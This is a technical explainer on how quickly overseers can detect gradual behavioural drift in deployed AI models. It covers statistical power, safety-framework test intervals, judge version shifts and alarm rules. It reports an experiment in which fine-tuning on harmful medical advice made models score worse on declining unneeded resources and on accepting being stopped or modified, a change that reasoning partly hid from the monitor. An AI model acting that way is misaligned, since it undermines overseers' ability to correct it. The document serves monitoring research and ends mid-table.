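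OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement includes a waiting period. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria and singled out this threshold as one of the few with numbers. OpenAI's models would cross it if a generational improvement took a fifth of the time it took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". The waiting period guards against a false alarm but adds to the detection delay. Three months at five times the 2024 pace would bring as much progress as 15 months did then. OpenAI would need an earlier warning to have its safeguards in place by the time a model crossed this threshold.

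### Test intervals in company policies and law

Few companies commit to regular tests. Seven of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored 10% or less on test frequency. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy scored 100% because it specified both a time and an increase in compute, but Anthropic has since replaced that version.

The table compares some of the published intervals. The entries for Microsoft and Naver, a South Korean internet company, come from Stelling and colleagues' assessment.

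| Policy | Time interval | Trigger based on growth |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 (2023) | 3 months | 4 times the effective compute |
| Anthropic, version 2.0 (2024) | 6 months | 4 times the effective compute |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | A Risk Report every 3–6 months | A significantly more capable model |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 (2025) | "Regularly" | A possible exceptional increase in capabilities |
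| Microsoft | At least every 6 months | None listed |
| Naver | 3 months | 6 times the performance |

Anthropic's current interval applies to reports, so the company may test its models more often than it publishes. For outsiders, though, time to detection depends on the reports. Each one describes Anthropic's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. A change that begins just after that date may not appear in a Risk Report for about seven months, long enough for a capability that doubles every four months to grow by a factor of 3.4.

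Anthropic has to publish a separate analysis sooner in some cases, such as when it publicly releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed. It also has to publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misaligned behaviour or automated research, but there is no fixed limit on the time before that determination.

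Google DeepMind and OpenAI have also moved away from numerical testing intervals. Google DeepMind's first framework, in May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, called for tests at every doubling of effective compute, but its April 2025 version tied tests to new or significantly changed deployments.

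Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Signatories must update their safety report on a model at least every six months if the model is among their most capable on the market. Between full assessments, they run lighter tests at trigger points they define themselves, such as a date or an amount of training compute.

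The code waives the six-monthly update in some cases, including when the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed. That exception is reasonable for an unchanged model, but a developer can't rule out a slow change without looking for it. The developer would need recent measurements to rely on the exception safely.

Decision and response times are even less certain than test intervals. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and that it is often unclear who has the final say. An overseer therefore cannot reliably estimate how many weeks such a decision will take. Drills would help by showing how long people actually take. Nvidia has committed to regular safety drills, which Stelling and colleagues rated above every other company's arrangements for escalating an incident.

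### Waiting for a jump

Stelling and colleagues criticise policies that base how often developers test on noticing a jump in capability. Developers run these tests to find out whether a capability has grown, so they can't rely on knowing the answer when they decide whether to test.

The objection is especially strong for gradual change. A capability that doubles every four months grows by about 19% a month and is eight times as great after a year. If a developer releases a slightly better version each month, no version may look exceptional compared with the one before. A policy that requires extra tests only after an exceptional increase might then not require any that year.

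Developers have a practical reason for wanting flexibility. Anthropic found that a three-month schedule made its teams prioritize frequent tests over more comprehensive tests and better methods. It once finished its evaluations three days late and says the extra days improved their quality. Some of its evaluations had also lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as asking it to reason step by step, though the company thought this was unlikely to have hidden much of that ability. It extended the interval to six months partly to avoid rushed work.

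The budget inequality shows how much better the slower tests would have to be. Moving from three months to six adds three months to the worst-case delay. If time horizons double every four months, the new test makes up for this only if it raises the alarm at a horizon about 40% shorter, which the system reaches three months earlier. A careful test could achieve that if the rushed one badly underestimated the model, but spending another week polishing the test probably would not.

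Timing tests by compute avoids much of the circularity, because a developer can record how much compute it has used without first measuring what the model can do. This works best if capabilities rise smoothly with compute, as Shah and colleagues assume, but less well for improvements that need little extra training, such as better tools or prompts. That is why Stelling and colleagues' criterion also includes a time interval.

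A developer can also run a short automated test every month and a comprehensive assessment every six months. The assessment would take place early if the monthly score reached a preset level, and on schedule otherwise.

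## Choosing a measure and finding the smallest change it can show

The statistical delay in the budget depends on the measure's precision, so anyone setting a budget needs to know in advance the smallest change the test can detect.

### What has to stay the same

A score can change because the system changed or because the test did. The operator can rule out a change in the test only by keeping the questions, baseline, settings and judge the same.

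If the travel operator wrote new questions every Monday, a difficult set would look like a decline. With fixed questions, the operator can compare each answer with the baseline answer to the same question, so differences in difficulty cancel out. Changing the questions can also affect the grading. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that a language model used as a judge may agree well with human graders on one set of cases and less well on later ones, even if the judge hasn't changed. Real conversations are still worth sampling, because a fixed set can't show a change in something its questions don't cover.

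The operator should store the full baseline answers as well as their scores. Kaplan kept every reply and could therefore regrade the old ones with a second judge. If the old version is still available, running it again beside the new one is better still. Kaplan's readings of one unmodified model differed by up to about 3 points between servers, roughly the smallest change the test could detect.

Customers of a hosted model have less control. All nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined offer dated or numbered versions, but only five document an identifier that customers can use to stay on one version. None published enough information for an outsider to confirm that the model it serves is the one its safety documents describe.

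The settings include the standing instructions, the length limit, how long the model may reason and the temperature, which controls how much its answers vary. A temperature of zero reduces that variation, but Abraham and Bucknall note that it doesn't guarantee the provider is still serving the same version. It also matters how unanswered questions are handled. In the main experiments, Kaplan asked a question again when the model used up its text limit before answering. A later experiment suggested that this hid part of the change, because the change was larger in the longest deliberations.

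Kaplan argues that an imperfect judge can still measure a change if it makes the same errors before and after, because those errors cancel out. The exception is a change entirely of a kind the judge cannot detect. When Kaplan's judge graded 600 replies a second time, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. The judge accounted for only 2–16% of the variability in the comparisons, and most of the rest came from randomness in the tested models. Adding questions would therefore improve precision more than improving the judge.

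### When the judge changes

The judge is usually a language model too, and its provider may replace it. If the replacement were more lenient and passed five more answers in every hundred, it would hide ten weeks of the travel assistant's decline.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, gave the same research proposals to older and newer versions of three open models. The newer Qwen model was more lenient, by about a third of the usual spread of scores. The newer Gemma model was stricter on a small set of test items, but its average score hardly changed on a larger pool. The newer Gemma model scored weak proposals lower and strong ones higher, so no single correction could restore the old scores.

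The newer Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote specific comments on each. This failure would be especially dangerous in a monitor, because an operator could mistake the steady score for evidence that the system is stable.

Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 judge calls before anyone relies on a new judge. The audit first checks whether the scores have collapsed onto one value, which would make the judge unusable. If the new judge ranks the items differently, the operator has to regrade the old material or keep the old judge. If all the scores have only shifted, a correction is enough. Zhang and Yang set the thresholds after seeing some of their data, so they present the audit as a proposal. When they applied it to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the result was that a correction was needed, and a larger sample confirmed that the newer model was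 stricter.

An operator who has stored all the answers can regrade both the baseline and the later answers with the new judge. This restores a fair comparison as long as the new judge can tell good answers from bad.

An unannounced change of judge is harder to handle. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses *anchors*, a fixed set of answers that people have already graded. The current judge keeps regrading them, mixed in with the product's new answers. Changes to the product can't alter the anchors, so if their scores move, the judge has changed.

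Li tested this by replacing one Gemini model with another that was slightly more lenient. The method detected the change in all 60 simulated runs with 200 anchors and one regrading for every five product answers, but in only 4 of 60 with 50 anchors and one regrading for every twenty answers. On a second set of data, the setup with 200 anchors detected the change in 50 of 60 runs.

Too few anchors can also lead the operator to blame the wrong system. In another test, Li made the judge much harsher. With the smaller arrangement, the product monitor usually raised its alarm well before the anchors showed any change, and the method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs. The check on the judge therefore has to detect changes faster than the monitor that depends on it.

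### One score for each trait

An average over several traits can hide a large change in one of them. In a preliminary run, Kaplan used 47 questions covering seven traits to test a model trained on harmful medical advice. The overall score fell by 2.6 points, well within the noise. But the scores for self-interest and accepting human oversight fell by about 18 and 16 points, although the oversight result was borderline.

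Kaplan chose these two traits for the main study because their scores had changed. Choosing traits this way risks picking ones that changed a lot partly by chance, so Kaplan wrote new questions for both. On the new questions, self-interest fell by 12 points.

Pooling topics can hide changes in the same way. In one of Li's partly simulated tests, answers got worse on only one topic. A monitor that pooled all the topics never detected the mild version of this decline at any of three sampling rates, but separate monitors for each topic did.

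Separate scores also raise the chance of a false alarm. If an operator tests seven independent traits, each with a 5% chance of a false flag, at least one will be flagged in 30% of readings of an unchanged system. It is better to track a few traits whose decline would do real harm and to use a stricter cut-off for each.

### The minimum detectable change

The *minimum detectable change* is the smallest true change that a test finds with a stated probability. For a probability of 80% and the usual two-sided test at the 5% level, it is 2.8 times the *standard error*, which is the typical size of the chance error in the measured difference between two readings.

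The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. The test flags a difference of more than 1.96 standard errors in either direction, which chance alone produces one time in twenty. If the true change were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measured difference would fall short of the cut-off half the time. The true change must be 0.84 standard errors larger than that to be detected 80% of the time.

The travel operator's test has a minimum detectable change of 3.2 points, so its standard error is about 1.1 points. It flags a measured fall of more than 2.2 points. By Kaplan's conversion factors, the true fall must be 3.7 points for the test to have a 90% chance of detecting it, and 4.1 points for a 95% chance. An overseer who worries more about missing a change than about a false alarm should plan with one of these larger figures.

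The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent questions, so halving the minimum detectable change takes four times as many questions. The operator would need 120 questions instead of 30 to detect a change of 1.6 points, and 480 to detect a change of 0.8.

Answers to Kaplan's six wordings of the same question tend to be correlated, so the analysis treats the 180 prompts as 30 questions. This correlation multiplied the variance of some comparisons by as much as three, so treating the prompts as 180 independent questions would have made the test look more precise than it was.

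An easier improvement is to measure the baseline more thoroughly. The baseline and the new reading both add chance error to the difference between them. If the operator averages many baseline runs before monitoring begins, almost all the remaining error comes from the new reading. This lowers the minimum detectable change by at most 29%, from 3.2 points to about 2.3.

Rare behaviour needs far more data. If two versions each give *n* independent answers, and the behaviour appears at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the standard error of the difference is

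√[(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *n*]

Suppose the rate of harmful answers more than doubles, from 0.4% to 0.9%. To detect that rise 80% of the time, the standard error has to be 0.5 / 2.8, or about 0.18 percentage points. Kaplan calculates that this takes about 4,000 independent answers from each version. A test of 200 questions would probably miss the change.

### Kaplan's experiment

Kaplan checked a behavioural test first with no change and then with known amounts of change. The study's two open models were Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason through a problem before answering but can also have this reasoning switched off, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which always answers directly.

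Thirty questions tested self-interest, meaning whether a model declines resources, access or autonomy that its task does not require. Another 30 tested whether it accepts being stopped or modified. A further 35 were harmful requests from a public benchmark, each in one wording. A separate language model judged the answers, and the score was the share it judged aligned, such as those that declined the extra resources.

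In the null tests, rises and falls on self-interest almost cancelled out, with an average difference of 0.6 points across the 40 set-ups. The test wrongly flagged 3 of 120 comparisons across the three sets of questions, compared with the six or so expected at a 5% error rate.

The minimum detectable change varied widely. The table gives the ranges, in percentage points, for comparisons in which Kaplan found little or no change.

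| Model | Typical self-interest score | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 95% | 2.5–3.2 | 5.2–5.7 | 11.1–14.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | 85% | 6.5–8.0 | 8.6–8.7 | 21.7–23.3 |
| Llama | 63% | 8.3–10.8 | 7.6–11.3 | 19.6–20.5 |

The same 30 questions give a less precise measurement for a less consistent model, because yes-or-no results vary most when the answers are evenly split. Kaplan estimates that detecting a 5-point change in self-interest would take 50 to 140 questions for Llama or for Qwen without reasoning.

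A score near 100% has less noise but leaves little room to measure improvement. Kaplan also tried a judge that graded answers from 1 to 7, hoping to catch smaller shifts. With reasoning on, 97% of the reference model's answers got the top grade, so the finer scale added little.

### The change that reasoning hid

Kaplan then trained copies of the models on 6,000 medical questions and answers. The questions were the same for every copy, but the share of subtly harmful answers ranged from none to all. The table shows how many points self-interest scores fell compared with a copy trained only on correct advice.

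| Harmful share of the training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | 4.7 | 15.0 | 30.4 | 36.1 | 42.9 |
| Llama | Not tested | Not tested | 18.6 | 26.5 | 30.6 |

With reasoning on, Qwen showed no detectable change until 90% of the advice was harmful, although the same weights were already 30 points worse at 75% with reasoning off. At 75%, the model also gave harmful advice on 2% of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42% with reasoning off.

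This matters for a detection budget because a steady change can look sudden. If the harmful share had grown over time, an overseer who tested only with reasoning on would have seen no change for a long time, then a jump of about 9 points. By then, any product using the model without reasoning would have been 36 points worse.

Readings of Qwen's internal activity support the view that the change was there all along. At 75% harmful advice, the reading for power-seeking had moved 71% of the way to its level at 100%. In a separate run, allowing 256 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning hid most of the effect, cutting the fall at 75% from 21 points to 5.

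Kaplan offers several explanations. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have changed mainly how the model answers directly. Reasoning may also let the model's original safety training take effect again. A small part of the effect arises because scores near the top have little room to differ. The model did not seem to be concealing bad intentions, since misaligned reasoning came before an aligned answer in fewer than 2% of replies.

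Whatever the cause, operators should test a reasoning model with reasoning both on and off, especially if they might later shorten or turn off the reasoning to save money.

Both models in the study are small, with 8 or 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. Kaplan caused the changes on purpose and didn't test any provider's updates. Most doses rest on a single training run. The doses are amounts of harmful data, not lengths of time, so the results can't show how fast a deployed system would change. Training on a second topic, risky financial advice, lowered Llama's self-interest score by 41 points. Qwen's fell by 6 points with reasoning on, but that result was no longer significant once Kaplan excluded answers that took no position.

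### What "no change found" rules out

A test that finds no change shows only that any change is probably below some size. Kaplan reports this size as an *equivalence bound*, the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval of the measured difference. The interval is 90% because the calculation combines two one-sided 5% tests, one for a rise and one for a fall.

For Qwen at 75% harmful advice with reasoning on, the measured fall was 1.2 points. The interval ran from a fall of 2.9 points to a rise of 0.9, so the bound is 2.9 points. A second copy trained on the same data had a bound of 4.3 points.

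At 25% harmful advice with reasoning off, the measured fall was 4.7 points, but the interval ran from a fall of 9.2 to a rise of 0.3. The usual test would report no significant change in either case, but in the second it could miss a fall of 9 points.

An operator uses the minimum detectable change to design a test and the bound to interpret a particular result. Suppose the travel operator measures a fall of 1 point. With a standard error of 1.1 points, the true fall could be as large as 2.9 points. The operator must raise the alarm before the loss reaches 4.5 points, because the assistant will lose another 1.5 during the three weeks needed to decide and respond. The bound of 2.9 points is low enough for the operator to wait for the next test, but a bound of 9.2 points would be too high, even if the test had not detected a fall.

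The operator should choose the acceptable limit before looking at the results. Kaplan used 5 points as a reference but did not fix it as a formal limit in advance. Zhang and Yang treat bounds derived from the data in this way as showing which effects can be excluded, not as proof that two versions are equivalent.

A bound also applies only to the set-up that produced it. Qwen's bound of 2.9 points did not hold with reasoning off.

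### Cheap outside checks for silent updates

Behavioural tests with enough questions are too expensive to run every hour, but much cheaper checks can show whether a provider has changed the model at all.

One method uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to each possible next token. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* sends the single letter "x" repeatedly and compares the average log probabilities for the first token of the reply. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. In experiments on open models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. But only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that offers many providers' models, return these probabilities.

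*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that needs only the model's ordinary output and uses *border inputs*, prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. At a temperature of zero, a model normally gives the same first token every time, so a small change in its weights doesn't show. On a border input, its answers alternate between the tied tokens, and even a tiny change can make it favor one of them.

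To find border inputs, the researchers sent short random prompts three times each and kept those that produced different answers. They sampled each of these prompts 50 times to build a reference. In later checks, they sent five of them three times each and compared the answers with the reference.

On a benchmark of deliberately altered open models, the method scored 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of changed and unchanged models. It still scored 0.87 when the change was a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The best competing method that used only ordinary output scored 0.61 at that cost, and reaching 0.88 with it would cost $67 a year.

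The researchers also monitored 53 commercial endpoints once a day for 23 days and identified lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the provider had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one. Hourly checks of these cheaper endpoints would have cost an average of $0.52 a year per endpoint. The method does not work on every endpoint because it needs border inputs, which the researchers found on 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched separately.

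An hourly check needs a strict alarm rule, because a false alarm rate of 1% per check would produce about 88 false alarms a year. Chauvin and colleagues counted a change only if it lasted at least four days, which guards against brief fluctuations but uses four days of the detection budget.

These checks show that a model has changed, but not whether it has become worse. The first token of a reply to a random prompt contains no useful information about honesty or travel advice, and a harmless software update could set off the check with the same kind of signal as a harmful one. Kaplan's internal readings had a similar weakness. For Qwen, even correct advice shifted the power-seeking reading, though it did not make the model's answers more self-interested. Harmful advice caused a further shift about half as large.

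The most sensitive checks also can't easily measure a slow decline over many updates. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) points out that an operator may have to find new border inputs after each change, which brings back the problem of the moving baseline. The paper's own system uses a fixed set of prompts for all models, so it can keep the same prompts after an update.

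The update check is most useful as a trigger for the full test. If it detects an update on Tuesday, the travel operator can run the full set of questions that day instead of waiting until Monday, and compare the answers with the original baseline. The operator should still run the Monday test when the check finds nothing, because changes to the assistant's instructions, memory or tools can also change its behaviour.

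## Calculating how long a slow trend takes to show

When the travel operator compares one Monday's reading with the baseline, it ignores the readings in between. A line fitted through the whole record uses all of them, and its slope estimates how fast the assistant is getting worse. If the decline is very slow, the operator can detect it much sooner with the line than with a single reading.

### The formula

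Suppose the operator takes *m* readings a week for *T* weeks, starting at the onset, while the true score falls steadily by β points a week. Each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of σ points, so the slope of the fitted line differs somewhat from the true slope. The variance of the fitted slope (its standard error squared) is σ² divided by the sum of the squared distances between each reading's date and the middle of the record.

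For evenly spaced readings, the average squared distance is about *T*²/12. There are *mT* readings, so the sum is about *mT*³/12, and the variance of the slope is about

12σ² / (*mT*³)

A longer record contains more readings and spreads them over more time, so an error in any one reading tilts the trend line less.

For an 80% chance of detection in a two-sided 5% test, the true slope has to be 2.8 standard errors, just as in the comparison of two readings. Squaring both sides gives β² = 7.85 × 12σ²/(*mT*³), so

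*T* = ∛(94σ² / (*m*β²))

The operator's σ is 1.14 points, the standard error used to calculate the test's minimum detectable change of 3.2 points. With weekly readings, a decline of 0.5 points a week takes about 8 weeks to detect, and one of 0.1 points a week takes about 23 weeks.

These figures are slightly high because part of the 1.14 points comes from the baseline, and an error in the baseline moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. If half the variance came from the baseline, the waits would be about a fifth shorter.

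### One reading or a whole line

The fitted line takes eight weeks to detect the decline, while a single reading could detect it after 6.4 weeks. The line is slower here because fitting it also requires estimating the starting level from a few noisy readings. It becomes the better method once the record has more than about 12 readings.

An operator who knows both the date of onset and the precise baseline can do better than either method by making the line start at the baseline on that date. This reduces the variance of the slope to a quarter of its size.

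| Method | Decline of 0.5 points a week | Decline of 0.1 points a week |
|---|---|---|
| One reading compared with the baseline | 6.4 weeks | 32 weeks |
| Fitted line | 7.9 weeks | 23 weeks |
| Fitted line with a known start | 5.0 weeks | 14.5 weeks |

A long earlier record can substitute for knowing the baseline exactly. *Power Computations for Intervention Analysis* (2016) revisits a 1990 calculation of how many years of data are needed to detect trends in ozone and other environmental measures. The original calculation treated the average level before the change as known. The later paper estimated it from 30 years of earlier data and got reasonably similar answers.

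The date of onset is harder to find out. An operator might know it if the decline began with an announced update, but otherwise it is safer to base the plan on the ordinary fitted line.

### Buying a shorter wait

The wait is inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of readings, so taking four times as many readings shortens it by only 37%, from 7.9 weeks to 5.0 for the faster decline and from 23 weeks to 14.5 for the slower one. Halving σ has the same effect and costs the same. The operator would need eight times as many readings to halve the wait.

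Testing only for a decline would shorten the operator's wait by about 8%. That is reasonable for a safety score, as long as nobody later uses the same test to claim that the assistant has improved.

Because of the cube root, testing less often delays detection only modestly, but the system keeps changing during the delay. In *A Power Analysis for Detecting Trends*, Gerrodette (1987) calculated how many aerial surveys would reveal a 5% annual rise in California's sea otters. Yearly surveys would take seven years and eight surveys. Surveying every three years would take only four surveys but nine years, by which time the population would have grown by 55% instead of 41%. Gerrodette notes that for a species in decline, the total change before detection may matter more than the cost of the flights. For an assistant whose answers are getting worse, the total decline may likewise matter more than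 the cost of testing.

### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that the record starts at the onset and that the operator tests the slope once, on a date chosen in advance. Testing every week would cause more false alarms, and a record that began long before the onset would lower the estimated slope. The operator needs a proper alarm rule to handle both problems.

The operator also has to know σ beforehand. If they estimated it from the same eight readings, the chance of detecting the faster decline would fall from 80% to about two-thirds, because the test has to allow for the uncertainty in σ. A ninth reading would raise it back above 80%. With so few readings, Gerrodette's exact version of the formula is also better, because it counts individual readings instead of treating time as continuous.

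The value of σ also changes during a decline. A yes-or-no score is about 30% noisier at 91% than at 95%, so readings become less precise as the assistant gets worse.

Published formulas give different times partly because they are set for different chances of detection. Li, Thompson and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying the Lead Time Required for a Linear Trend to Emerge*, give a quick rule for climate trends, in which *T* is about 3.6 × (σ/β)^(2/3). For the travel assistant, it gives 6.3 weeks for the faster decline and 18 for the slower one. But that is the time at which the true slope equals its margin of error, when a test would still miss the trend half the time. For a 90% chance of detection, the operator would need 8.8 and 26 weeks, respectively.

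Li and colleagues also tested the full version of their formula on 30 simulations of the same warming climate, which differed only in their natural variability. They compared the dates it gave with the dates by which 29 of the 30 simulations showed warming. Maps of the two sets of dates looked very similar, which supports using this kind of calculation when the trend is nearly straight and the noise is well understood.

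### When readings resemble their neighbours

The formula treats the error in each reading as independent of the last one, but real errors often persist. If one unusually warm month tends to follow another, a few in a row can look like a trend. This resemblance between successive errors is called *autocorrelation*, and φ measures it, with 0 meaning none and values near 1 meaning that errors fade slowly.

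Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, studied the problem for environmental measures such as ozone and ultraviolet radiation. Their formula gives the number of years of monthly data needed for a 90% chance of detecting a trend of β a year:

[(3.3σ/β) × √((1 + φ)/(1 − φ))]^(2/3)

Without autocorrelation, this is the same calculation as the operator's, with 3.3 standard errors in place of 2.8. The 12 in the variance cancels because there are 12 readings a year. For a measure that changes by 5% a decade while its monthly values vary by 10%, Weatherhead and colleagues calculate that the trend takes 16.3 years to detect if φ is 0 and 23.4 years if φ is 0.5.

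Autocorrelation lengthens the wait because correlated readings partly repeat one another. According to *The significance of trends in long-term correlated records* (2014), a long record of *n* readings contains roughly as much information about a trend as *n*(1 − φ)/(1 + φ) independent ones. When φ is 0.5, three readings contain about as much information as one independent reading. The table applies this correction to the travel assistant.

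| φ between weekly readings | Decline of 0.5 points a week | Decline of 0.1 points a week |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.9 weeks | 23 weeks |
| 0.2 | 9.0 weeks | 26 weeks |
| 0.5 | 11.4 weeks | 33 weeks |
| 0.8 | 16.4 weeks | 48 weeks |

The bottom row is the least reliable. *Power Computations for Intervention Analysis* found that a similar approximation could be off by as much as 17% at φ = 0.8, though it worked very well when φ was 0.6 or below.

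An operator who ignored autocorrelation would also get more false alarms. If φ were 0.5, the usual 5% test would flag a trend in an unchanged assistant about 26% of the time.

Testing more often helps little if errors last for weeks. Suppose φ is 0.5 for readings a week apart and the errors fade at a steady rate. Then φ would be about 0.91 for readings a day apart, and testing daily instead of weekly would shorten the time needed to detect the trend by only about 1%.

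There is some evidence that errors in language-model tests persist. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave the same physics problem to one dated version of GPT-4o ten times every three hours, from August to October 2025. Regular daily and weekly patterns accounted for about 20% of the variation in the average scores, and the combined pattern spanned about 14 points out of 100 from lowest to highest. They suggest that the provider may serve the model differently when its servers are busy, but they could not observe this directly. They studied only one problem and one model, so other tests may show a weaker pattern or none.

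The operator can guard against a daily pattern by testing at the same hour every Monday, so that the pattern affects every reading about equally. If the test started an hour later each week, the pattern could look like a trend.

Tschisgale and Wulff found no significant trend over the three months. But even if their 6,930 answers had been independent, a drift would have had to reach about 0.24 points a week for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Correlated errors would raise that threshold, so the study could easily have missed a decline of 0.1 points a week. Vogel, Rosner and Kirshen (2013), in *Likelihood of societal preparedness for global change*, criticise this kind of gap in environmental research, where thousands of studies test for a trend with little or no attention to the chance of detecting one.

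A short record gives a poor estimate of φ. Weatherhead and colleagues give the example of a Japanese ozone station where the formula predicts a wait of 13.6 years. If φ is estimated from only two years of data, the true wait could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 20 years. The choice of noise model matters too. *Naturally Trendy* (Cohn and Lins, 2005) points out that people seldom dispute the size of an observed trend, but its statistical significance depends on subjective assumptions about the process behind the noise. An operator should therefore run the test on an unchanged system for as long as possible before relying on a precise waiting time.

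### When the instrument changes halfway

Weatherhead and colleagues also calculated how much longer it takes to detect a trend when an instrument is replaced partway through a record. If the replacement shifts all later readings by an unknown amount, analysts have to estimate that shift as well as the trend. A change halfway through the record is the worst case and lengthens the wait by up to 59%. For the travel assistant, a new judge could therefore lengthen the wait from 7.9 weeks to about 12.5.

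Ignoring the shift would be worse. If a judge that scored five points more leniently replaced the first one halfway through a 20-week record, the fitted line would show only a quarter of the assistant's decline.

Running both instruments side by side for a while reduces the uncertainty that a shift between them adds to the estimated slope. In one of Weatherhead and colleagues' examples, an unknown shift made the slope's standard error 1.8 times as large as it would have been with no shift. Good comparative measurements reduced that to 1.2 times. For the travel assistant, regrading the stored answers serves the same purpose.

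### Why slow drift can be the easier case

Slow drift takes longer to detect, but it also takes longer to do serious harm. If the harm becomes intolerable after a loss of *L* points, a steady decline takes *L*/β weeks to get there. The share of that time that passes before detection is

*T*β/*L* = ∛(94σ²β/*m*) / *L*

The share grows with the cube root of β, so detecting a slower decline takes a smaller share of the time available. Suppose the assistant can lose 10 points, instead of the six assumed earlier, before the loss becomes intolerable.

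| | 0.5 points a week | 0.1 points a week |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the loss is intolerable | 20 weeks | 100 weeks |
| Time until detection | 7.9 weeks | 23 weeks |
| Share of the time used | 39% | 23% |
| Points lost at detection | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| Time left to decide and respond | 12 weeks | 77 weeks |

The slower decline leaves more than six times as long to decide and respond. It gives the operator more readings for every point lost, so the line shows the decline at a smaller loss. The slower decline is easier to detect only because the operator keeps the whole record. Someone who compared single readings with the baseline would detect both declines at a loss of 3.2 points, after 32% of the time available.

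### When slow drift is harder

This advantage depends on the decline staying steady. Suppose instead that the loss starts at 0.01 points and doubles every ten weeks. It also reaches 10 points after about 100 weeks, but the fitted line takes about 75 weeks to detect it, compared with 23 for the steady decline. At that point the assistant has lost less than two points, yet the loss will reach 10 points in about 25 weeks. An operator who extended the fitted line would expect to have far longer.

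Slow drift is also worse when each bad answer adds to the harm. If the assistant answers 1,000 questions a week, the faster decline produces about 155 additional bad answers before detection and the slower one about 266. The slower decline adds fewer bad answers each week but goes undetected for nearly three times as long.

A fixed decision date also removes the advantage. If the operator has to decide after 12 weeks whether to renew the provider's contract, the test will almost certainly have detected the faster decline by then, but there is only an 18% chance that it will have detected the slower one.

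The operator would also lose the advantage by letting the baseline move. A line fitted only to the latest eight weeks has about a 9% chance of flagging the slower decline at any given test, not much higher than the 5% chance of flagging an assistant that hasn't changed. Waiting longer doesn't help, because each new reading replaces an old one.

Finally, some errors affect many readings at once, so taking more readings does not average them out. Leroy, Anderson and Ohring (2008), in *Climate Signal Detection Times and Constraints on Climate Benchmark Accuracy Requirements*, show that instrument uncertainty, as well as natural variability, can obscure a climate trend. The differences of up to about 3 points that Kaplan found between servers are errors of this kind. If the provider could move the assistant between servers without telling the operator, a loss of less than 3 points might be due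 to the move. A decline of 0.5 points a week would take 6 weeks to exceed that margin, and a decline of 0.1 points a week would take 30. In both cases, the delay would use up 30% of the time available, however many questions the operator asked.

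## Choosing an alarm rule when the start date is unknown

The trend formula assumes a single test of a record that starts when the decline does. The travel operator tests every Monday, and a decline could begin in any week or not at all, so its alarm rule has to work without a known start date.

### Why a weekly 5% test raises false alarms

If the errors are independent, an operator who runs a 5% test on an unchanged system every week has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

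Testing the whole record each week doesn't solve the problem, because a false alarm is certain given enough tests. Suppose that after each new reading, the operator averages all readings so far and tests whether the average differs from the baseline. The chance of having raised a false alarm is 5% after the first reading, 19% after ten and 32% after fifty. The average drifts up and down at random, and each test may catch it at an extreme.

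It is more useful to choose the false alarm interval, written γ, and derive the cut-off from it. Even with an interval of 200 weeks, or nearly four years, there is a 23% chance of a false alarm in the first year. For that interval, an operator who looks only at the latest reading and only for falls needs a cut-off of 2.6 standard deviations, or 2.9 points. This rule is the control chart Walter Shewhart introduced in factories in the 1920s. It is simple but slow to find small changes because it ignores all earlier readings.

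### The CUSUM rule

In 1954, the statistician E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence from successive readings. His rule is called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. Each week, the operator takes these steps:

1. Subtract the new score from the baseline to get the fall.
2. Subtract an allowance, equal to half the change the rule is designed to find.
3. Add the result to last week's total. If the new total is negative, set it to zero.
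4. Raise the alarm if the total exceeds a threshold.

The allowance is half the change because a score midway between the old level and the new one is equally likely under both. A lower score is evidence of a change, and a higher one is evidence against it. Resetting the total to zero prevents a long run of good scores from offsetting later bad ones.

The table shows invented readings for the travel assistant. The assistant's baseline is 95%, and its readings have a standard deviation (σ) of 1.14 points. The operator designs the rule for a fall of one σ, so the allowance is half of that, or 0.57 points. The threshold is σ × ln 200, or 6.04 points. The assistant starts losing half a point a week just after the test in week 3.

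| Week | Score | Fall | Fall minus allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.8 | −0.8 | −1.37 | 0 |
| 2 | 93.9 | 1.1 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 95.3 | −0.3 | −0.87 | 0 |
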